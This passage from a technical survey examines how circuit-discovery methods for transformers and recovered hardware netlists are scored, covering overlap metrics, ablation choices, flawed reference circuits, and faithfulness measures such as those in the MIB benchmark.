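The paper also lists the heads in its final Docstring circuit, which allows a check at a single setting. Five of the nine distinct heads listed are in the reference, for a precision of 56% and a recall of 63%. These figures probably understate the result. Three of the four extra heads belong to a larger circuit that the original analysts found to work better. Two of the three missing heads, 0.2 and 0.4, are irrelevant on these prompts according to Conmy and colleagues, but their absence lowers recall as much as that of any other head.

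### Edge Pruning

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) uses gradient descent to select edges. Each edge gets an adjustable weight between 0 and 1 that mixes its normal activation with the one from a corrupted prompt. Training keeps the circuit's output close to the model's while pushing most weights towards 0, and the method then rounds each weight to 0 or 1.

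Although Edge Pruning selects edges, Bhaskar and colleagues scored its overlap with the human analyses by node. They argue that those analyses had identified the important components but not the edges between them. They counted a node as recovered if the circuit contained at least one of its edges. Edge Pruning had a slightly larger area under the curve than ACDC on IOI and a slightly smaller one on Greater-Than.

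On an IOI dataset with many sentence templates, Edge Pruning and ACDC both removed 96.6% of the edges after seeing 200 examples. Edge Pruning's circuit stayed much closer to the full model, with a KL divergence of 0.25 compared with 0.92 for ACDC. Node overlap barely reflects this difference. Bhaskar and colleagues prefer behavioural scores for circuits, partly because human analysts usually test one ablation at a time and can miss interactions.

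### Learning from known circuits

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (August 2026) reports the newest edge scores. Its method, Graph Circuit Learning, trains a graph neural network on 25 model-task pairs with known circuits, then scores the edges of 16 others. The test models are small and partly synthetic, and their circuits are known by construction.

The median edge AUROC was 0.946, but a quarter of the test cases scored about 0.84 or less. The median was still 0.926 when the network could not pass information between connected edges, which suggests that most of the signal comes from each edge's own features. An adapted version of PGExplainer, a method for explaining graph neural networks, learned a separate mask for each case and had a median of 0.950.

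These results are close to 0.95, the AUROC of both rankings in the earlier example, and one of those rankings had no correct edges in its top 100. The AUROC therefore can't show that the highest-ranked edges would make a usable circuit. Average precision, which the study also reports, is a better guide to that. The study's main AUROC uses only ten circuit sizes, so it also reports a version that uses every threshold.

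### Nodes or edges

Node scores don't measure how the recovered components are connected. Suppose a reference links ten heads, each in a different layer, with 12 edges. A method that finds the ten heads and returns all 45 possible connections between them has perfect node precision and recall, but its edge precision is only 12/45 = 0.27. Another method could return the same heads with 12 entirely different edges. Its node scores would still be perfect, but its edge recall would be 0.

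Conmy and colleagues give both scores for the same methods. ACDC's are close when it optimises KL divergence with resampled activations, but they separate when it optimises each task's own metric:

| ACDC, optimising the task metric | Edge AUC | Node AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.972 | 0.938 |
| Greater-Than | 0.461 | 0.766 |
| IOI | 0.589 | 0.777 |

On Greater-Than, ACDC finds the right nodes much more reliably than the right edges. The node score alone would not show this difference.

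Edge scores can be higher than node scores, as they are for ACDC on Docstring with both objectives. One reason may be that a single wrong edge can add a wrong node, which raises the false-positive rate more for nodes because there are fewer of them. In the IOI graph, one extra edge raises the edge false-positive rate by 0.003 percentage points, while one extra head among the 118 outside the reference raises the rate for heads by 0.8 points. Edge and node AUROC also have different chance levels of precision, so a difference between them does not by itself show whether edges or nodes are harder to find.

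The choice between scoring nodes and scoring edges also affects tests of how a circuit behaves. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing edge of the selected nodes, instead of only the selected edges, could raise a circuit's accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. A claim about connections therefore needs an edge score. If the reference names only heads, a node score represents it more faithfully than a score based on edges added afterwards.

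### Edges of unequal importance

Precision and recall weight every edge equally. If five of the 100 reference edges carry the information that decides the answer, a method can miss all five and still have a recall of 0.95. A method that finds those five and 20 minor edges has a recall of 0.25, but it may be much more useful to someone trying to understand how the model does the task.

Bhaskar and colleagues removed individual edges from the full model and the same edges from the circuit, then compared how much each removal changed the output. Edges that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit. Removing other circuit edges changed the circuit's output slightly but had no effect on the full model.

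One could weight recall by each edge's measured effect, so that it estimates the share of the reference circuit's total effect that the returned edges account for. The estimate would be approximate because edge effects are not additive. Missing a crucial edge would still lower the score more than missing a minor one, and a paper could report this score alongside ordinary recall.

### Edges that can replace one another

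A model may have two routes for the same information. If ACDC removes the first, the second can still carry the information, so the output hardly changes. ACDC then has to keep the second, but testing them in the opposite order could leave the first in the circuit instead. If the reference contains only the discarded route, that route counts as a false negative and the kept route as a false positive, although the choice between them was arbitrary. Conmy and colleagues observed in one case that the order in which ACDC tested edges affected the results.

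Repeated runs suggest that such choices are common. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning from 12 random starting points and compared all 66 pairs of circuits for each task. The KL divergence barely changed between runs, but the Jaccard index for edges was mostly between 0.5 and 0.7. For two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of J, precision and recall both equal 2J/(1 + J), which is 67% to 82% for this range. A good circuit would therefore get a mediocre score if another from the same method were the reference.

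The variation can be even larger. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC repeatedly on a copying task, sampling new prompts of the same type for each run. The average Jaccard index between runs was 0.795 for a model with 70 million parameters, but only 0.385 for one with 1.4 billion. An index of 0.385 corresponds to a precision and recall of about 56%. Their other tests indicated that the different circuits carried out the same computation.

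This sets a practical limit on overlap scores. If repeated runs of the method that produced a reference overlap by only 56%, a new method that scores 56% against that reference may have found an equally good circuit. Papers should report the overlap between repeated runs next to the overlap with the reference, so readers can judge how much agreement to expect.

Overlap between two circuits also depends on the denominator. Bhaskar and colleagues extracted circuits from CodeLlama-13B for the same logic task, presented with instructions or with worked examples. The circuits had 1,041 and 1,464 edges and shared 653. They report an overlap of 62.7%, which is the shared fraction of the smaller circuit. The shared fraction of the larger circuit is 44.6%, and the Jaccard index is 0.35. All three are far above chance, since two random circuits of these sizes in a graph of 3.9 million edges would share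 less than one edge on average.

Repeated runs can also improve the reference. In the copying experiments, Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits from prompts with rare words, common words and a mixture. Of the edges that ACDC selected under every condition, 57% to 82% appeared in all three runs, compared with 1% to 2% of the edges specific to one condition. Keeping the edges that most runs selected raised circuit accuracy by about five percentage points. A reference built this way could give full weight to stable edges and less to edges that appear in only some runs, so that a method would lose little for selecting different edges in place of the less stable ones.

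## How the choice of reference changes the score

If the reference has errors or divides the system at a different level of detail, the score changes for reasons unrelated to the recovery method.

### Register names

A chip's register names record what the designer declared, which may not match how the hardware uses the bits. A designer can declare a 64-bit value as one register or as two 32-bit halves, and synthesis may produce the same netlist either way. Meade and colleagues warn that such choices in the source code can change the reference without changing anything an analyst sees. They then set this problem aside and assume one correct partition per netlist. Albartus and colleagues, who built DANA's reference from register names, call that reference an approximation.

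Suppose the designer declared 512 flip-flops as eight 64-bit registers, and a method returns sixteen 32-bit groups, one for each half of a register. This output scores 0.86 on NMI and 0.63 on ARI. If the designer had declared the halves separately, the same output would score 1 on both. The 0.14 difference in NMI is larger than LADA's average gain over DANA.

Designers often group unrelated one-bit flags under a single name in a status register, so a method that keeps the flags apart can lose points even if no logic connects them.

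### Elements that belong to two parts

Partition scores require each element to be in exactly one reference group, but some signals belong to two words. Meade and colleagues say this can happen when redundant signals are merged or when a control signal changes a wire's role. They think the worst case is probably a mistake in the designer's code that survives into the netlist.

Optimisation across module boundaries creates the same ambiguity for gates. If an adder and a comparator both need the XOR of the same two bits, the synthesis tool can build one gate and connect it to both. If 50 gates in a 1,000-gate netlist are shared this way, two people who assign all 50 differently would each score 95% against the other's reference, although neither made a mistake. Tests that keep module boundaries during synthesis avoid this ambiguity.

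The analyst's netlist may also differ from the one used to make the reference. Karadağ and colleagues note that almost all netlist methods assume an error-free netlist, while netlists recovered from images of a chip contain errors. If a misread wire appears to connect two registers, a method could group them in a way that is correct for the recovered netlist but wrong for the original design. Karadağ and colleagues propose testing methods on netlists that contain realistic errors and come from several optimisation strategies.

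### Words, modules and cores

Scores also depend on whether the reference groups flip-flops by word, module or core. For example, a chip with 256 flip-flops might have two cores, each with four modules of four 8-bit words. The table shows the scores for this chip when a perfect recovery at one level is compared with a reference at another.

| Recovered | Reference | Purity | NMI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
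| Words | Modules | 1 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| Words | Cores | 1 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Modules | Words | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| Modules | Cores | 1 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Cores | Words | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.06 |

The method found every word but has an ARI of 0.06 here, which would normally suggest that it had found almost nothing. The hierarchical ARI equals 1 in all five rows.

Module boundaries help less with separating control from data, because a single module can contain both. The division can also be hard to find in the netlist. Karadağ and colleagues note that feedback in real designs often joins control and data flip-flops in one large loop, while several detection methods assume that control logic forms its own small loop.

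### Circuits traced by hand

Conmy and colleagues warn that the human-traced circuits they used as references for language models probably include unnecessary edges and miss more important ones.

Conmy and colleagues also had to decide which edges some of these circuits contained. The published Greater-Than circuit includes all connections from earlier layers to the queries of certain middle-layer heads. These would have made up more than half of the reference, so they kept only the connections from early MLP layers. For Docstring, they used the 37 edges that the original analysts had thought most important but had never tested, because the analysts lacked software for ablating edges individually.

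Conmy and colleagues ran each reference circuit alone and compared it with the full model:

| Task | Reference edges | Measure | Full model | Reference alone | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1,041 | Logit difference | 4.11 | 3.24 | 0.44 |
| Greater-Than | 262 | Probability difference | 84% | 72% | 0.078 |
| Docstring | 37 | Logit difference | 0.48 | −1.6 | 1.1 |

On average, the Docstring reference favours a wrong variable name over the correct one, so a method could match it perfectly and still return a circuit that fails the task. When optimising logit difference, ACDC found a 98-edge circuit with a logit difference of 0.32 and a KL divergence of 0.67, which is lower than the reference's. Yet ACDC had its highest edge AUROC on Docstring.

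*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) checked the IOI reference one component at a time by resampling each component's activation and recording how often the model's answer changed over 10,000 prompts. The average was 2.8% for components in the reference and 0.9% for the others. But a quarter of the reference components had an effect of 0.8% or less, which is no higher than the median outside the reference. Some of these may still take part in the task, since other heads can compensate when one is ablated.

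The comparison excludes the first MLP layer, which Wang and colleagues had not studied. Replacing this layer changed the model's answer 99.9% of the time. Gupta and colleagues write that the standard reference used to test ACDC also omits it, but Conmy and colleagues describe their edge list as including connections between the MLP layers and the circuit's heads.

### A compiled program and its position edge

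Tracr, a compiler by Lindner and colleagues, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer that runs it exactly. The programmer knows what every head and MLP layer does, so the reference should be free of human error.

On two tiny models produced by Tracr, ACDC did perfectly with zero ablation but poorly with resample ablation. With resampling, its edge AUROC was 0.679 on x-proportion, which computes the share of tokens so far that are "x", and 0.200 on the model that reverses lists.

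Miller and colleagues traced the problem on x-proportion to a single edge. For the input y, x, z, x, w, the model returns 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5. The first MLP layer marks each "x", and an attention head in the second layer averages the marks up to the current position. The head selects which tokens to include by their positions, which it receives through a direct edge from the input. The edge also carries the tokens themselves, but the head doesn't use them.

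Whether the edge belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation:

- Zero ablation erases the positions. The head can no longer tell which tokens to average, so the edge is necessary.
- With resample ablation, the replacement might come from the input z, w, w, y, x. The third token of that input is also in position 3, so the head receives the same position information as before. The output does not change, and the edge is unnecessary.

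Suppose the rest of the circuit is a chain of three edges, from the input to the MLP layer, then to the head, then to the output. A method that resamples activations and returns exactly these three edges has perfect precision and recall against the resample reference. Its recall against the zero-ablation reference, which has a fourth edge, is 3/4.

Conmy and colleagues scored resampling methods against the zero-ablation reference. When Miller and colleagues used the resample reference, ACDC, SP and HISP all recovered both Tracr circuits perfectly. SP and HISP may also have improved because of the switch to scoring edges, so ACDC's improvement is better evidence that the zero-ablation reference had lowered the earlier scores.

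Conmy and colleagues knew that resampling could miss edges that carry only positional information. Their appendix describes giving the corrupted inputs random positions so that resampling would disturb that information too. It is unclear whether the low-scoring runs included this change.

Both references are valid. Miller and colleagues argue that researchers have to decide whether working out the positions is part of the task and choose the ablation accordingly. The same applies to IOI, where zero ablation also tests the mechanism that makes the model predict a name, while mean ablation tests only how the model chooses between names.

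### The ablation behind a human reference

Circuits traced by hand also depend on the choice of ablation, because the analysts used ablation to decide what to include. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. For IOI, Wang and colleagues tested their circuit by replacing whole heads with average activations at selected token positions, while ACDC resamples individual edges at every position. If only one of these tests detects a component's effect, the ROC curve counts the disagreement as an ACDC error.

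Miller and colleagues tested the same IOI circuit with several ablation methods. They measured faithfulness as the share of the full model's logit difference that the circuit retained, which was 87% in the original study. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. When they ablated edges at the selected positions, which best matches the circuit Wang and colleagues proposed, the median was well above 100%. Ablating at every position lowered the score, and resampling generally gave lower scores than mean ablation. The score also rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the mean activations.

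The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging the logit differences first gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, for an average of 288%. Some individual IOI prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

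For Docstring, ablating edges with mean activations gave much better results than with resampled activations. The reference's logit difference of −1.6 came from resampling edges, which may explain part of the poor result.

The lowest possible score can depend on the ablation method. In one task, a model has to name an athlete's sport from three options. Mean ablation of the whole model left about a third of the answers correct, as random guessing would. Resample ablation left none correct, because it inserted activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport.

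If the original analysts had used another of these tests, they might have trusted their circuit less or included different edges. Later methods would then have been scored against a different reference.

### Models trained to follow a circuit

Most weights and activations in Tracr models are zero, so a method that works on them may fail on an ordinary transformer. Gupta and colleagues instead trained transformers to follow known circuits. Their benchmark, InterpBench, has 85 models based on Tracr programs and one based on a simplified IOI circuit.

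They first assign each part of the known circuit to a component of the new model, then train the model with three penalties:

1. They resample the activation of an assigned component and make the same replacement in the known circuit. The model is penalised if the two outputs differ.
2. They resample the activation of an unassigned component. The model is penalised if its output is no longer correct.
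3. They run the model normally and penalise wrong answers.

An earlier method, interchange intervention training, lacked the second penalty, which discourages unassigned components from influencing the output. Suppose a program computes 3x + 2 and one assigned component does the same, while one unassigned component adds x and another subtracts it. The model passes the first and third tests, but the unassigned components still influence the output. For x = 1, replacing the value of the component that adds x with its value for x = 4 changes the output from 5 to 8.

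Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main Tracr-based models until each passed both replacement tests on every validation example. In further checks with resample ablation, almost no unassigned component affected the output, and the largest effect was 9%. Mean ablation gave similar results.

In InterpBench models, zero ablation did not reliably separate the components assigned to the reference circuit from the unassigned ones. In a model that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, zeroing the median unassigned component changed the output 75% of the time. In a spam detector, zeroing the assigned components had no effect, while zeroing one unassigned component changed the output 10% of the time. A zero-ablation method could therefore correctly find the components that affect the output when zeroed and still score badly on InterpBench.

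When all the unassigned components were mean-ablated together, accuracy ranged from 63% to 100% on the classification tasks but fell to zero on x-proportion. Gupta and colleagues counted an x-proportion answer as correct if it was within 0.05 of the right value. Allowing an error of 0.25 raised accuracy to 84%, but that tolerance is generous when all the correct answers lie between 0 and 1.

They suggest that ablating so many components at once produces activations that don't normally occur in the model. Another possibility is that some unassigned components back each other up, which wouldn't show when they are replaced one at a time. For 69 later models, Gupta and colleagues replaced random sets of unassigned components together to discourage such backups.

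On the 16 main models, ACDC had significantly higher edge AUROCs than SP and EAP. Its advantage over a version of SP that selects edges was small, since a randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen SP score only about 54% of the time. ACDC did not differ significantly from a version of EAP that averages gradients over several points. Gupta and colleagues conclude that these two methods are equally good on these tasks, but a non-significant difference across 16 models does not establish that.

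The training method may also have affected the ranking. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in these models, perhaps because they had trained the models to pass every test. They suggest the small gradients as one reason for the weak results of SP and ordinary EAP, which might do better on models with larger gradients.

### More than one correct circuit

Scoring against a single reference also assumes that only one circuit is correct. Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible subnetwork alone and found 85 that always gave the right answer. A benchmark that used one of these as its reference would penalise a method for returning any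 of the other 84.

They then looked for logic gates that could describe each neuron's behaviour, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. They also started from two possible algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms fitted, with 159 perfect matches in total.

These matches passed the same kind of replacement test that InterpBench applies to assigned components, so passing it does not show that a circuit is unique. InterpBench's second test rules out circuits that omit a component with an effect of its own.

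Méloux and colleagues found that the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. They also trained a network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

One objection is that these counts include circuits with unnecessary parts. Adding a harmless neuron to a working circuit produces another working circuit, so researchers could accept only the smallest circuits. Méloux and colleagues reply that sparsity was not enough to identify a single explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that researchers should reject an entirely different explanation just because it has one extra node.

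Some of the circuits may also be incomplete descriptions of the same mechanism. A network may have two routes to the answer that can each work alone, even though the full network uses both. A test that only runs circuits in isolation would accept each route separately. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, drawn from research on causal abstraction, that requires a causal justification for leaving out any component.

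They also consider the pragmatic reply that several explanations are acceptable if each lets researchers predict or control the network. This reply is reasonable for many uses of a circuit, but it weakens the case for scoring overlap with a single reference.

It is also unclear how far results from such small networks apply to language models. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge the difference, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why. Their own results give some reason to think it might shrink, because networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations per gate, at least up to four gates. Language models perform far more tasks, so they may have fewer valid explanations for each one.

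Different circuits for one task can also indicate different mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on variants of the same task can share few edges and work poorly on each other's prompts. Its method therefore groups prompts that the model seems to process similarly and finds a separate circuit for each group. In the copying experiments by Bayat Makou and colleagues, by contrast, circuits with different edges appeared to carry out the same computation. Testing each circuit on the other's prompts can help distinguish these cases. The circuits may be interchangeable if both still work, but otherwise a single reference for the whole task would mix two mechanisms.

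### Scoring against an imperfect reference

The easiest improvement is to state the ablation along with the reference, including the replacement values, whether they apply to nodes or edges, and the token positions. For compiled models, researchers can also test which edges are necessary under the ablation their method uses and build the reference from the results. This is harder for circuits traced by hand because the original analysts may not have tested every edge.

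Researchers could also score a method against several references. If the references are equally valid circuits, the highest score is fairer than the score against one chosen arbitrarily. But taking the highest of several scores also inflates the result by chance, so random circuits of the same size should be scored the same way for comparison. If the references represent different mechanisms, a separate score for each is more informative.

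A reference can allow more than one answer for disputed elements. In the earlier netlist, a method could get credit for either label on the 50 shared gates, while the other 950 would still have one correct label. The paper should report both numbers, since a reference that accepts too many alternatives would make the task easier.

Researchers can score chips at several levels because the designer's code often contains both register names and module boundaries. For transformers, they can report heads and edges separately, and can merge a head's query, key and value inputs when the reference doesn't distinguish them. Gupta and colleagues merged these inputs because their training constrained only whole heads. Researchers should choose the main level before running the test. Otherwise, they could emphasise whichever level gives their method the highest score.

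## Scoring a recovered part by its behaviour

Researchers can score a recovered part without a reference by running it and comparing its output with the whole system's. For transformer circuits, the standard criteria come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which tested whether its 26-head circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) was faithful, complete and minimal. All three criteria use F(C), the average logit difference when only the circuit C runs and all other attention heads are mean-ablated.

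### Faithfulness and backup heads

Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as the gap between the full model M and the circuit:

|F(M) − F(C)|

The full model had a logit difference of 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, or 13%, hence the 87% that the original study reported.

A circuit can have a small gap and still be missing components that the model uses. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the heads that copy the correct name, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The team identified eight of these backup heads. The backups contribute little while the name movers are present, so a circuit can omit all eight and still pass a faithfulness test.

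For comparison, Wang and colleagues built a circuit without the backup heads and the two negative name movers. Its faithfulness score was 0.1, at least as good as that of the full 26-head circuit. Including these ten heads therefore did not improve the faithfulness score, even though they belong to the mechanism.

### Completeness

To test completeness, researchers remove the same subset K of the circuit's components from both the circuit and the model. For every K, the incompleteness score should be small:

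|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Suppose a model has two separate routes to the answer, each sufficient alone to give a logit difference of 3.5. A circuit containing only one route is perfectly faithful. If K is that whole route, removing K from both leaves the circuit empty with a score of 0, while the model still scores 3.5 through its other route. The incompleteness score is the difference, 3.5, which shows that the circuit is missing a route.

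The difficulty is finding the right K. A circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶, or about 67 million, subsets, and each one requires running both the circuit and the model on many prompts. Wang and colleagues sampled subsets in three ways:

- They drew ten subsets at random.
- They removed one functional group at a time, such as all the name movers.
- They built ten subsets greedily, adding one head at a time to make the incompleteness score as large as possible.

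Random subsets are unlikely to expose a backup mechanism. Each head has a one-in-two chance of being in the subset, so the chance that a subset contains all of a given group of eleven heads is 1 in 2,048. Removing whole groups is more effective, but only if the researchers have already grouped the heads correctly.

The 26-head circuit looked complete when tested on random subsets and the functional groups, but the greedy search found subsets with incompleteness scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not explain most of them.

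The smaller comparison circuit failed the tests on random subsets and functional groups, which distinguished it from the better circuit, but the greedy search found similarly large scores for both. A report of completeness should therefore state how the researchers chose the subsets, because a low score on a few random subsets is weak evidence of completeness.

In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) also see no obvious way to choose sensible subsets. They consider measuring completeness by overlap with a human-traced circuit instead, but such a circuit may be unreliable.

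### Minimality

Removing one component at a time is too strict a test of minimality, because a name mover looks unnecessary while the other two can do its work. Wang and colleagues therefore allowed themselves to remove a set K first. A head v passes if there is some K for which removing v as well makes a large difference:

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

For a name mover, K could be the set of other name movers. Completeness has to hold for every subset, whereas a single suitable K is enough to show that a head has a role. All the heads passed, but the threshold was low, and some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value, or roughly 0.04.

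Wang and colleagues also used their circuit to predict a mistake the model would make. The circuit identifies the wrong name by detecting that it occurs twice, so they added a sentence that repeated the correct name too. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the increase. They acknowledge that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit. Still, the test checks whether the explanation holds for new inputs, which the three scores do not measure.

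### Normalized faithfulness

Later studies usually turn the gap into a fraction. If m is the task score and ∅ is the empty circuit, with everything ablated, normalized faithfulness is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Faithfulness is 0 for the empty circuit and 1 for the full model. On the Greater-Than task, Hanna and colleagues measured a probability difference of 0.81 for GPT-2 Small on the original prompts and −0.46 on corrupted ones. A circuit with a probability difference of 0.50 would have a faithfulness of (0.50 + 0.46) / (0.81 + 0.46) = 0.76. Dividing 0.50 by 0.81 would instead give 0.62, and the same method would give the empty circuit a score of −0.57.

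The formula does not restrict f to values between 0 and 1. Suppose name movers add 5 to the logit difference, negative heads subtract 1.5, and the empty circuit scores 0. The full model then scores 3.5. A circuit with only the name movers scores 5, so its faithfulness is 1.43. If the circuit also omits name movers that contribute 1.5, its faithfulness becomes exactly 1, although it now has two errors instead of one.

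Errors can also cancel between prompts. If the model's logit difference is 3.5 on each of two prompts and the circuit's is 6 on one and 1 on the other, both average 3.5 and f is again 1. Miller and colleagues found this kind of spread in the IOI circuit. Faithfulness varied by up to 50 percentage points across the middle half of the prompts, depending on the set-up, and was consistently higher for one order of the names than for the other. They recommend reporting the worst case along with the average.

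Averaging the size of the error on each prompt prevents this cancellation. In the two-prompt example, the average error is 2.5. KL divergence, which Bhaskar and colleagues use, also prevents it, because it compares the outputs prompt by prompt and is never negative. Circuits of very different sizes can still get the same score. On Bhaskar and colleagues' larger IOI dataset, Edge Pruning found a circuit that was as faithful as the next-best method's but had 2.65 times fewer edges.

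Normalized faithfulness is least stable on single prompts, where the denominator can be tiny or negative. In an example from Wu and Barez, the full model scored 0.17 on a multiple-choice marketing question and 0.39 on the corrupted version, so corruption raised its score. The circuit scored 0.09, worse than the full model, yet its faithfulness was 1.32.

Wu and Barez propose normalized deviation faithfulness (NDF), which can be written as

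NDF = 1 − min(|1 − f|, 1)

NDF penalises overshooting and undershooting equally and stays between 0 and 1. The marketing circuit scores 0.68. Because the score is bounded, circuits with faithfulness of 2.15 and −1.57 both score 0, so readers can't tell from the score whether a circuit overshot or undershot.

### The two MIB measures

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, argue that researchers had been using faithfulness for two different purposes. Some wanted the components that help a model do a task, while others wanted every component that affects the task, including harmful ones. MIB has a measure for each purpose. Both use the faithfulness f of a series of circuits, where k is the share of the model's edges in the circuit:

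- Integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under f as k goes from 0 to 1. Higher is better.
- Integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between f and 1, or ∫|1 − f| dk. Zero is best.

CPR is higher when a circuit outperforms the full model, but CMD counts this as an error. For example, if every circuit smaller than the full model has a faithfulness of 1.5, CPR is 1.37 and CMD is 0.37 with the sizes that MIB tests. If every smaller circuit has a faithfulness of 0.5 instead, CPR falls to 0.62 but CMD is still 0.37.

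Mueller and colleagues average over circuit sizes so that a method's score does not depend on one threshold. They test circuits with 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges and join the results with straight lines to compute an area. Most of these sizes are small, but the larger circuits account for most of the area. Circuits with at most 1% of the edges together have 1.4% of the total weight, those with at most 5% have 7.4%, and the circuit with 50% has 40% by itself.

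A method could therefore recover nothing at 5% of the edges or below, recover everything from 10% upwards, and have a CMD of only 0.07. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports failures at 5%, where edge attribution patching (EAP) was used to find IOI circuits in GPT-2. One circuit had a faithfulness of 0.07 on the type of prompt used to find it, and another had −0.85. MIB's EAP circuits for GPT-2 must do better at this size, because a faithfulness of 0.07 there would alone put CMD above the published 0.03. For readers who care about small circuits, f at those sizes is more useful than the area.

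Comparing circuits of different kinds also requires a common unit of size. MIB counts a node as all of its outgoing edges, and one dimension of a node's output vector as the corresponding fraction of those edges. This makes node-level circuits large by this measure, which Mueller and colleagues say is likely why these circuits score poorly.

### MIB's results and its known circuit

The benchmark covers IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions on four language models. It includes only the pairs of model and task where the model gets at least 75% of the answers right. The private test set for IOI contains names and objects that are absent from the public data, so a circuit has to work on examples unlike those used to find it.

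The best achievable CPR and CMD values are unknown for an ordinary model. Mueller and colleagues therefore trained another model, in the style of InterpBench, to implement a known IOI circuit, and used AUROC to score how well each method ranked its edges. The table gives this AUROC score next to CMD for IOI on two ordinary models.

| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 Small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 |
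|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP, resample ablation | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Exact edge patching ablates each edge in turn and measures the effect that EAP only estimates. The two IG variants of EAP average gradients at several points between the corrupted and original runs. Information flow routes ablates nothing and keeps an edge if the vector it carries is similar to the vector at its destination. Uniform gradient sampling learns which edges to keep.

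Exact edge patching has the best CMD on GPT-2 but ranks the edges of the known circuit worse than random scores do. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have run this slow method on too few examples, and point out that it ignores interactions between edges. Information flow routes has the same AUROC as EAP-IG-inputs but a far worse CMD on both language models.

These results come from different models, so a method could do well on one and badly on another without contradiction between the metrics. The AUROC column also comes from a single trained model. Random scores should average 0.5, so the 0.44 suggests differences of a few hundredths in that column mean little.

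The choice of ablation also affects CMD. EAP scores 0.03 on GPT-2 when it uses resample ablation to find the circuit and 0.29 when it uses mean ablation. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the benchmark tests circuits with resample ablation. But mean ablation gave the higher AUROC on the known circuit.

They conclude that EAP-IG-inputs did best on average across CMD and CPR, with EAP-IG-activations, EAP and uniform gradient sampling remaining competitive.

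### The 2025 shared task and later use

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a public competition on MIB in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team combined the scores of several existing methods. Another kept only edges whose effect had a consistent sign across resampled data, and controlled the share of helpful edges in the circuit. The third scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges.

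The combined method had the highest CPR on IOI with GPT-2, at 2.43 compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs. CMD left less room for improvement because several baselines already scored between 0.00 and 0.03. The best entries lowered a typical score from 0.03 to 0.02, a difference so small that it could come entirely from circuits with 1% of the edges or fewer, or from a slight improvement at 50%. Some entries did well on only one model. Path scoring, for example, had a CMD of 0.02 on IOI with GPT-2 but 0.57 with Qwen-2.5.

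On IOI with Gemma-2, EAP-IG-inputs had a CPR (average faithfulness over all circuit sizes) of 3.20 and a CMD (average distance of faithfulness from 1) of 0.04. These scores cannot come from the same circuits, because an average faithfulness of 3.20 implies an average distance from 1 of at least 2.20. The benchmark must therefore have scored two series of circuits, presumably one with the most helpful edges and one with the edges of largest effect in either direction. The circuits with the high CPR behave very differently from the model, since they prefer the correct answer more than three times as strongly on average.

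Researchers have continued to use the two measures. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) uses both to test a method that accounts for interactions between components. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports CMD for its attribution method on Llama 3.1, but notes that MIB's graph of heads and MLP layers is coarser than the single-neuron circuits it mainly studies. A good CMD is therefore only indirect evidence about circuits of single neurons.

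### High overlap with low faithfulness

Hanna and colleagues compared overlap with faithfulness. They took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the human-traced IOI circuit and found that its faithfulness was 0%. The corresponding Greater-Than circuit had a faithfulness of 51%, even though its node recall was also at least 90%.

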